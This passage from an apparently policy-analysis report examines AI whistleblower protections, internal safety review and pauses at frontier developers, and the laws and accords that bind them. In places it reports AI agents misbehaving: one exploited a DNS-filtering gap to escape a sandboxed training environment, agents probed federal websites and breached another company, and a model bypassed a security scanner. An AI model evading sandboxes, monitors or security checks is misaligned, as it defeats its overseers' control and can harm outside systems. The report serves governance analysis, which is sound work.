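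Employees who report concerns also risk losing equity. According to self-reported data that Gitau and colleagues cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as lost pay. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer with a $250,000 salary and $2.9 million in unvested shares, and her case takes a year. If the court counts only her salary, double back pay gives her $500,000. She might recover some of the shares as other damages, but she couldn't be confident of that when deciding whether to report. Gitau and colleagues propose that the bill explicitly cover equity.

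Their other amendments include:

- protection for reports that a company has broken a state AI law
- a presumption of retaliation if the company punishes someone within 90 days of a report
- permission for foreign staff to stay and work in the country while their complaints are pending
- a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, even if the company never enforces them
- fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and criminal penalties for individuals who retaliate deliberately.

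Even the bill's supporters disagree about whether to protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch advise against this in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide published the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the United States, although both also signed the document by Gitau and colleagues. There is a precedent for government staff, however. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had lost his job after telling a reporter about planned security cuts. For employees of private companies, a federal right of this kind would be a large change, and AI companies would probably fight it harder than any other part of the bill.

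Even an amended law might not cover every danger that worries AI researchers. Iskander Haykel of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that "public health" may include some catastrophic risks, but that it is less clear whether the term includes more unusual ones, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

### What the companies publish

A company can promise more protection than the law requires, but staff can rely on that promise only if they know its terms. According to Transformer, in December 2025 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic was about to become the second. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs.

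| Company | Public whistleblowing policy in December 2025 | Signed the safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | About to publish | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes |

Transformer found OpenAI's policy quite general, with little detail on how the company would protect someone who used it. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee who made the report later sued. Those lawyers might focus on protecting the company from the report instead of fixing the problem. Ganz and Koch recommend putting the board in charge of the reporting channel, with no role for executives or company lawyers.

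Companies without a public whistleblower policy may still have a good internal one. The EU code requires its signatories to tell their workers about their policy every year, and publishing it on a website is only one way to do this. SB 53 also requires an annual notice or a permanent workplace display for covered employees. But outsiders can't compare policies that only staff can read, and job applicants can't check them before joining.

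AIWI has campaigned for companies to publish their policies. It also wants them to publish how many reports employees make and what happens to them, which its founder, Karl Koch, calls "Level 2 transparency". OpenAI had not committed to this. The figures would be more informative than the policy, because readers can't tell from a well-written procedure whether employees trust it or whether it works. Koch told Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not name it.

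A contract can still limit what a former employee says in public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a public policy director at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a book critical of the company. Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. On stage in London in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips and let another speaker answer whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

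### One warning to four people

A hypothetical safety researcher at a large frontier developer assesses the risks of unreleased models. The company is testing how well a new model can hack, and nobody watches the AI agents overnight. She believes they could escape and attack other computers. No law specifically requires overnight monitoring, and the company hasn't promised it in its published safety framework. She reports her concern to her manager, then a regulator, then an independent evaluator and finally a journalist, and her protection depends on where she works.

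| Law | Manager | Regulator | Independent evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | Probably, usually after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| EU Directive | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Probably not | Sometimes, if she reasonably suspects a breach |
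| Proposed federal law | Uncertain at first | Probably, if the company has failed to respond | No | No |

California law protects her conversation with the manager only if she has good reason to expect an attack that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. An agent that might break into a hospital network or a power grid could meet that test, but one that might steal a few files from another AI company probably would not. New York law requires only a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but a court might doubt that stealing files endangers either.

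If she worked in Dublin under an Irish contract, she would have to argue that weak monitoring breached the AI Act's duties on risk and cybersecurity, or defeated their purpose. She would keep her protection even if she was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. She would be safer using the company's formal reporting channel, because a casual remark to her manager might not count as a report. Under the proposed federal law, the manager could reply that the company had not yet failed to respond, because she had only just reported the problem.

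She can safely report to California's Attorney General if her fear meets SB 53's threshold. In New York, she should normally have told her manager first, as she has here. In Ireland, she could go directly to the national authority or the AI Office. If her employer has signed the EU code, it has also promised not to punish her for giving the authorities well-founded information about a systemic risk, even if the test turns out to be lawful.

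An independent evaluator may understand an employee's warning better than any other recipient, but none of these laws clearly protects the employee for giving it. This gap could matter in a case like Korbak's, since he says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. A company can authorise staff to talk to an evaluator, but permission under a contract is weaker than a legal right, and the company and employee may later disagree about what it covered. The law could protect the employee if the evaluator is part of the government. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

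Going to a journalist is her riskiest choice in the United States. The company could dismiss her and perhaps sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, though talking to a reporter is not automatically illegal. In the EU, the law might protect her if the authorities had ignored her or if she reasonably feared irreversible damage, provided she could point to a suspected breach of the law.

If the company had promised in its framework to monitor such tests at all hours, leaving the agents unwatched would violate California's SB 53. She could then report it to the Attorney General without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. Colleagues outside the safety team could also report it to any government agency under section 1102.5.

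## Can internal review stop or delay a dangerous model?

The law can protect an employee who warns about a dangerous model, but someone with authority still has to stop or delay it. Frontier developers make that decision through internal review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have procedures that can stop a model, and OpenAI used its own in 2026 to halt training and slow a release. But executives make the final decision, and the best-documented pauses lasted days or weeks and followed an accident.

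### How OpenAI reviews a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It focuses on "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold of about 50 victims.

Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they treat a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have become dangerous. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals could hide an ability that a determined attacker would bring out. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The testers can record their doubts, but the group decides what the results mean. It can ask outside experts for a deeper study before deciding.

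The framework has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and its own rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

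Engineers then describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the advisory group judges whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. The group can recommend a release, more testing, or a change such as restricting the model to vetted customers, but it can't order any of these. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". He or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair.

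Even if the group unanimously opposes a launch, the chief executive can approve it the same day. The board can reverse him, but only if its Safety and Security Committee hears about the dispute in time. Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the framework, but the company doesn't have to delay the launch for either.

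OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines created vetoes over training runs, which are stronger than the advisory group's recommendations. However, the vetoes do not cover release, and everyone who holds one works under the chief executive. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so reviewers may have to decide on a weaker argument than the term "safety case" suggests.

In November OpenAI added one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to customers. The first move gets less public attention, but it greatly increases what a model can do. A model in the research environment has no internet connection. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the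 new rules. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. The advisory group "may" examine the decision at each stage, but it is unclear how often it does.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive makes decisions together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The company informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires one before large-scale internal use. Google's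 internal governance councils judge whether the case is adequate.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Safety and evaluation teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision; approves changes to the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and evaluation teams | Internal governance councils | The framework gives Alphabet's board no specific part |

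On paper, a safety official has the most power at Anthropic, where the chief executive shares the decision to approve a model with one. But since 2024 that official has been Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large financial interest in the company's success. Google DeepMind divides the decision among committees. This may make it harder for one executive to force a launch, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who approved a model or whether anybody objected.

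Reviewers at all three companies may also have to answer the argument that a competitor has already taken the risk. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Its new framework allowed it to release riskier models with safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model rated "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. Under OpenAI's conditions, it would have to confirm the rival's release, admit publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google has written that its precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 for much the same reason.

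### Jonas Schuett's proposal for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a check on internal reviewers in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Many large companies, including banks, divide risk management among three groups. Managers deal with risks day to day, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors are company employees, but they report to the board of directors instead of the executives.

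An auditor at a frontier developer would check whether staff had run every test the framework requires, whether the summary given to executives matched the logs, and whether the safeguards promised for the last model existed. She wouldn't decide whether a model was safe. In the earlier hypothetical, an auditor who compared the managers' summary page with the log would have found the problem even if no engineer had looked.

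Schuett thought auditors would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and how well the company was managing them. This could help OpenAI's safety committee, which is part-time and has no known staff of its own. Schuett also suggested that whistleblowers could go to the auditors. With that option, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach might have reached the directors without relying on those executives to pass on the warning.

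He acknowledged that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not be good enough to recognise bad practice. A board can reduce the risk of capture by hiring the head of audit and setting that person's pay itself. Finding competent auditors is harder, since few people understand how to test a frontier model and most of them probably already work for a developer. The board could also fail to act on an accurate report from a skilled auditor.

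In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They could do some of an internal auditor's work with more independence. But they come for an agreed task, while an internal audit team would still be there six months later to check whether anyone had acted on its findings.

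### The pauses of August and September 2026

Internal review can delay a model when a test result is alarming, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unreleased model. The company disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It would also slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

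OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By 3 September it was releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The review had therefore changed how OpenAI built and released Astra, but the launch still came only 27 days after the first public warning.

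Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. The framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI halted only part of the work. It could argue that the rest already met the new security requirements, and that in early August it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. But in 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising the update, so it was working out the rules for Critical models while building one.

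OpenAI made the promise in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold at the time of publication. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restarted them one by one as they met new security standards. By then, monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

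Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard instead of pausing for a fixed time. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom also thought the effort was genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted fears from researchers across the industry, which gave OpenAI another reason to pause because it needs to retain those people.

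The next pause followed an escape on 20 September. OpenAI had given an AI agent a search task in a training environment with a stored copy of the web and no live connection. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the team took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, the team took about five times as long as it allowed.

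OpenAI admitted that its safety case had wrongly assumed the model "could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reviewers had accepted that safety case, which also relied on monitoring to detect any escape, and the monitors did detect the escape. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company also decided not to restart the run, although the training already penalised escapes of this kind.

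The same newspaper reported that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own models reached outside systems during tests. Moving that many people away from products is expensive, so it is better evidence of restraint than a promise.

### Did restraint come before or after exposure?

Developers have also held models back without first suffering an embarrassing incident. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. Its leaders say they waited partly because they feared starting a race. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once people had copied them. It released the model on 5 August. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations,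 so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

| Restraint | What the public knew when it began |
|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Almost nothing about the model |
| OpenAI postpones its open-weight model, July 2025 | No incident involving the model |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leak had revealed the model, but no harm from it |
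| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI limits work on Astra, 7 August 2026 | The breach, but not Astra's test results |
| OpenAI stops one training run, 20 September 2026 | Nothing about that escape |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September 2026 | Disputed |

The last row depends on which date is right. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, five days before it told the public. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by IANS, staff stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The company may therefore have stopped the affected run before anyone outside knew about the escape,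 and paused the rest when it was about to face bad publicity.

In these cases, the decisions made before any exposure mostly concerned release, when a company has a finished model and can choose how to sell it. OpenAI stopped training on a large scale only after its agents had broken into another company, although two employees had already warned about weak monitoring. Because the breach had an outside victim, it was also hard to hide, and OpenAI had to expect questions about what it was doing to prevent another.

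This record is biased both for and against the companies. They choose which delays to announce, and may announce the ones that make them look careful. But when a review stops a bad idea in its first week, there is nothing to announce. OpenAI has described one case that it could easily have kept private, in which it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model had bypassed a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. The safety committee's two requests for delays became public only in court.

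Astra is the strongest evidence that review can work before damage is done, because OpenAI slowed down in response to a test rather than an accident. But the test came weeks after the breach, when executives, legislators and OpenAI's own staff were already alarmed. No one knows whether the same result would have slowed OpenAI down without that alarm.

### When safety commitments gave way

Reviewers need researchers who can tell them whether a safeguard works. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that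 managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI presented the change as a way to spread safety research across the company. That could be sensible, since researchers who sit next to the engineers may notice problems sooner. But a separate team has a leader who can object for it, and others can see when its budget shrinks. OpenAI later also disbanded two smaller groups, one that studied whether the world was ready for advanced AI (October 2024) and one devoted to the company's mission (February 2026). The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that several senior alignment staff and OpenAI's head of ethics had left by August 2026.

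Commercial deadlines have also shortened safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were over. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Under the company's framework, a chief executive can't easily ignore a bad test result, because the advisory group keeps a record of it, but he can more easily set a launch date that leaves too little time for the tests to find a problem.

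In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by any model with High hacking ability before the company uses it internally at large scale. OpenAI took the requirement to cover only models that could also act alone for long periods, and told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The wording supports either reading to some extent, and the people who interpret ambiguous rules may also be the ones who want to launch.

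Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. The company openly dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also committed the company to publish a plan for improving its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

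Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a rule that depended on a clear answer was hard to apply. Governments had not introduced the regulation the company had hoped its example would encourage. It also doubted that any one company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. According to TIME, Anthropic still committed to delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

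The argument about competitors is serious. If a careful developer is three months ahead and pauses for six, a less careful one takes the lead, and the dangerous model still arrives, three months later than it would have. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The old promise also let Anthropic's safety researchers tell executives that the company had bound itself to stop. Now they have to persuade executives that stopping would be wise.

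After dropping the promise, Anthropic still showed restraint by delaying a model's pre-training. But its leaders could have decided against that delay without breaking their own policy.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

In November 2023, OpenAI had a nonprofit board on which investors had no vote, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive for any reason. On 17 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley) removed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details.

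Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, quickly offered Altman a job and said it would hire any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

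The letter is probably the most effective use of insider influence in OpenAI's history, and it restored the executive whom the board had tried to remove. As Hirschman would have predicted, it worked because the staff could credibly threaten to leave and the company was worth little without them. Many of the staff admired Altman and distrusted directors who would not explain themselves. Staff also had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered, or how many people signed because their colleagues had.

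People still disagree on whether the dispute was about safety. Toner said on a 2024 podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes a meeting at which Altman said a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found approval for only one. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his removal. It also found that his conduct did not require dismissal.

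These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but a part-time board learns about safety reviews mainly from the chief executive, and it can't do its job if it can't trust what he says. Internal auditors would have given the directors another source of information.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee six months later, and at first Altman sat on it. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, he left the committee and the company made it an independent body, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Accounts of its power to delay a launch differ, but under the Preparedness Framework it can at least demand reports from the executives. OpenAI says it presents important changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to the committee "for oversight", which is less than asking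 for approval.

Delaying a launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and staff are less likely to threaten to resign over it, so the committee has a better chance of winning a dispute than the board did in 2023. If Altman refused to comply, however, the directors' last resort would again be to remove him, and he, the staff and the investors all know that this failed in 2023.

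Anthropic has tried to protect its directors from this kind of pressure with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees' only stock in the company is a special class that lets them elect some of the directors. In April 2026 their latest choice gave directors elected by the Trust a majority on the board. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive. The Trust itself can't veto a model, and under the Responsible Scaling Policy the board only had to consult it before changing the policy. The Trust and the chief executive have not had a public conflict, so nobody knows which would prevail.

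A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company included this provision when it set up the Trust in 2023, in case the arrangement failed, but did not publish how large the majority must be. The threshold matters more if the company's shares are listed on a stock market. The founders, employees and early investors knew about the Trust when they joined, and many of them support its purpose. Pension funds and traders who buy shares on an exchange may care more about the next quarter's revenue, and could object if directors elected by the Trust held back a profitable model.

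Listing could also strengthen the directors in some ways. A listed company has to describe its voting rules to investors, so outsiders can check how secure the Trust is. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which requires its directors to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. If it were listed, shareholders with as little as $2 million in stock could sue if they believed the directors had failed to do so. A few investors who worried about safety could afford that, though the law gives directors wide discretion and a court would probably hesitate to overrule a decision to launch a model. Employees would also have influence, as they did at OpenAI, and once their shares trade on an exchange, they can see every day how much money a delayed model costs them.

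## Do safety standards written by AI companies bind them?

In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was company policy, and no outsider had the power to enforce it. Other company rules have become harder to abandon. Lawmakers in Europe and California have turned the safety framework, an idea a few people worked out in 2023, into a legal duty backed by fines. But the companies still choose much of the wording in their frameworks, and the agreements they signed or proposed in the autumn of 2026 carry no penalty.

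### From company document to law

In 2023 staff at Anthropic and METR, which was then part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, helped develop the idea of tying each dangerous ability to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic published a framework based on this idea in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company set its own danger levels, judged its own test results and could rewrite its framework at any time.

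At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would say what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Governments gained no right to inspect or fine the companies. Even so, the promise probably hurried Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. But each company still decided what counted as intolerable, so it could keep its promise by setting the level high.

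The European Union's AI Act made some of these safety practices compulsory. According to Kodama and Chen, its safety rules apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the EU AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from AI companies, researchers and campaigners.

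Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless they can class it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. That is more time than companies have always allowed for testing. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly compressed its own safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week. Signatories must also protect their models against thieves, disloyal staff and a model copying itself out of the company. They must tell the AI Office within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five if someone steals its weights.

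The Code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act still applies to Meta. Kodama and Chen explain that a company in this position has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using models internally, normally every three months. Officials could then learn about dangers in models that are never released to customers. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027, but it will require more detailed frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with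 California's usual 15 days.

| Step | What companies had to do | Who can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, 2023 | Nothing beyond what they chose to promise | The company | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, as a promise | Anyone who reads it | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act and Code, enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, by following the Code or in another adequate way | The AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
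| California's SB 53, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

The two laws set very different maximum fines. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. A lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which executives may fear more than the fine.

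SB 53 also holds developers to what they write, which makes a precise promise easier to enforce than a vague one. Suppose one company writes that it will run 400 hacking tests before staff use a new model, and another writes that it will test "as appropriate". If each runs 350, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. The Act limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover and by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a cautious lawyer would still advise a company not to commit to a specific number of tests.

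A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate document. If a promise appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but not in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for legal purposes, OpenAI could argue that California cannot fine it for breaking that promise.

### Who writes the technical standards?

A law may require a company to test its models properly, but someone other than the lawmakers usually has to define a proper test. SB 53 requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The people who write those standards and practices can therefore influence what the law requires.

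In July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum, which only companies can join, shares safety information among its members and publishes reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Nobody has to follow these reports, but a developer can cite them as evidence of what the industry regards as good practice.

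ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards, run a joint committee on AI in which national standards organisations vote. Many of the experts these organisations send work for technology companies, because drafting a standard can take years and someone has to pay for the experts' time. A multinational may have staff in several national delegations, so counting countries' votes is a poor way to measure its influence. The committee wrote ISO 42001, one of the standards OpenAI says it draws on. An auditor can certify that a company manages AI according to this standard, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

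The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also have a joint AI committee, and the European Commission has asked it for standards to support the AI Act. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A committee of engineers, many of them from the industry, can therefore decide in practice what a loosely worded duty means. Most of this work concerns sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, and the Code currently matters more for frontier models. But Kodama and Chen note that if a European standard existed for frontier models, the AI Act would let their developers rely on it instead of the Code.

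### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports.

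This is close to the internal audit that Schuett proposed, with an outsider added. But the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. He told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing. Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. That agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have been able to bring a case over a broken public promise.

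The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The Accord does not rule out later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

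The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor had examined anything.

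The Accord also does not define who may be an auditor. Desai (2026) warned in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but accountants have needed similar rules for the same reasons.

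Even a well-qualified evaluator may be unable to publish its evidence. In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, under terms that let the company remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose Anthropic's cuts. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers had to accept METR's judgement.

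Anthropic has promised evaluators more access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it announced a plan to embed staff from several outside organisations. They would have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams, and would verify its safety practices and report incidents. If they can publish their reasons as well as their verdicts, the plan would go further than the Accord, which specifies little about what an auditor may see.

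The Accord changes more at some companies than at others. OpenAI already had a board safety committee and had asked METR to examine the Hugging Face breach, so it was already doing much of what the Accord describes. Meta had refused the EU Code and its rules on outside evaluation, and probably has more to change.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Monitoring models through their written reasoning is useful, and some employees have tried to write a shared standard before companies give up the practice. A company that rejects a design that hides this reasoning could fall behind one that accepts it for better performance. If every developer would prefer models with readable reasoning but fears being the only one to give up the extra performance, an agreement could help them all.

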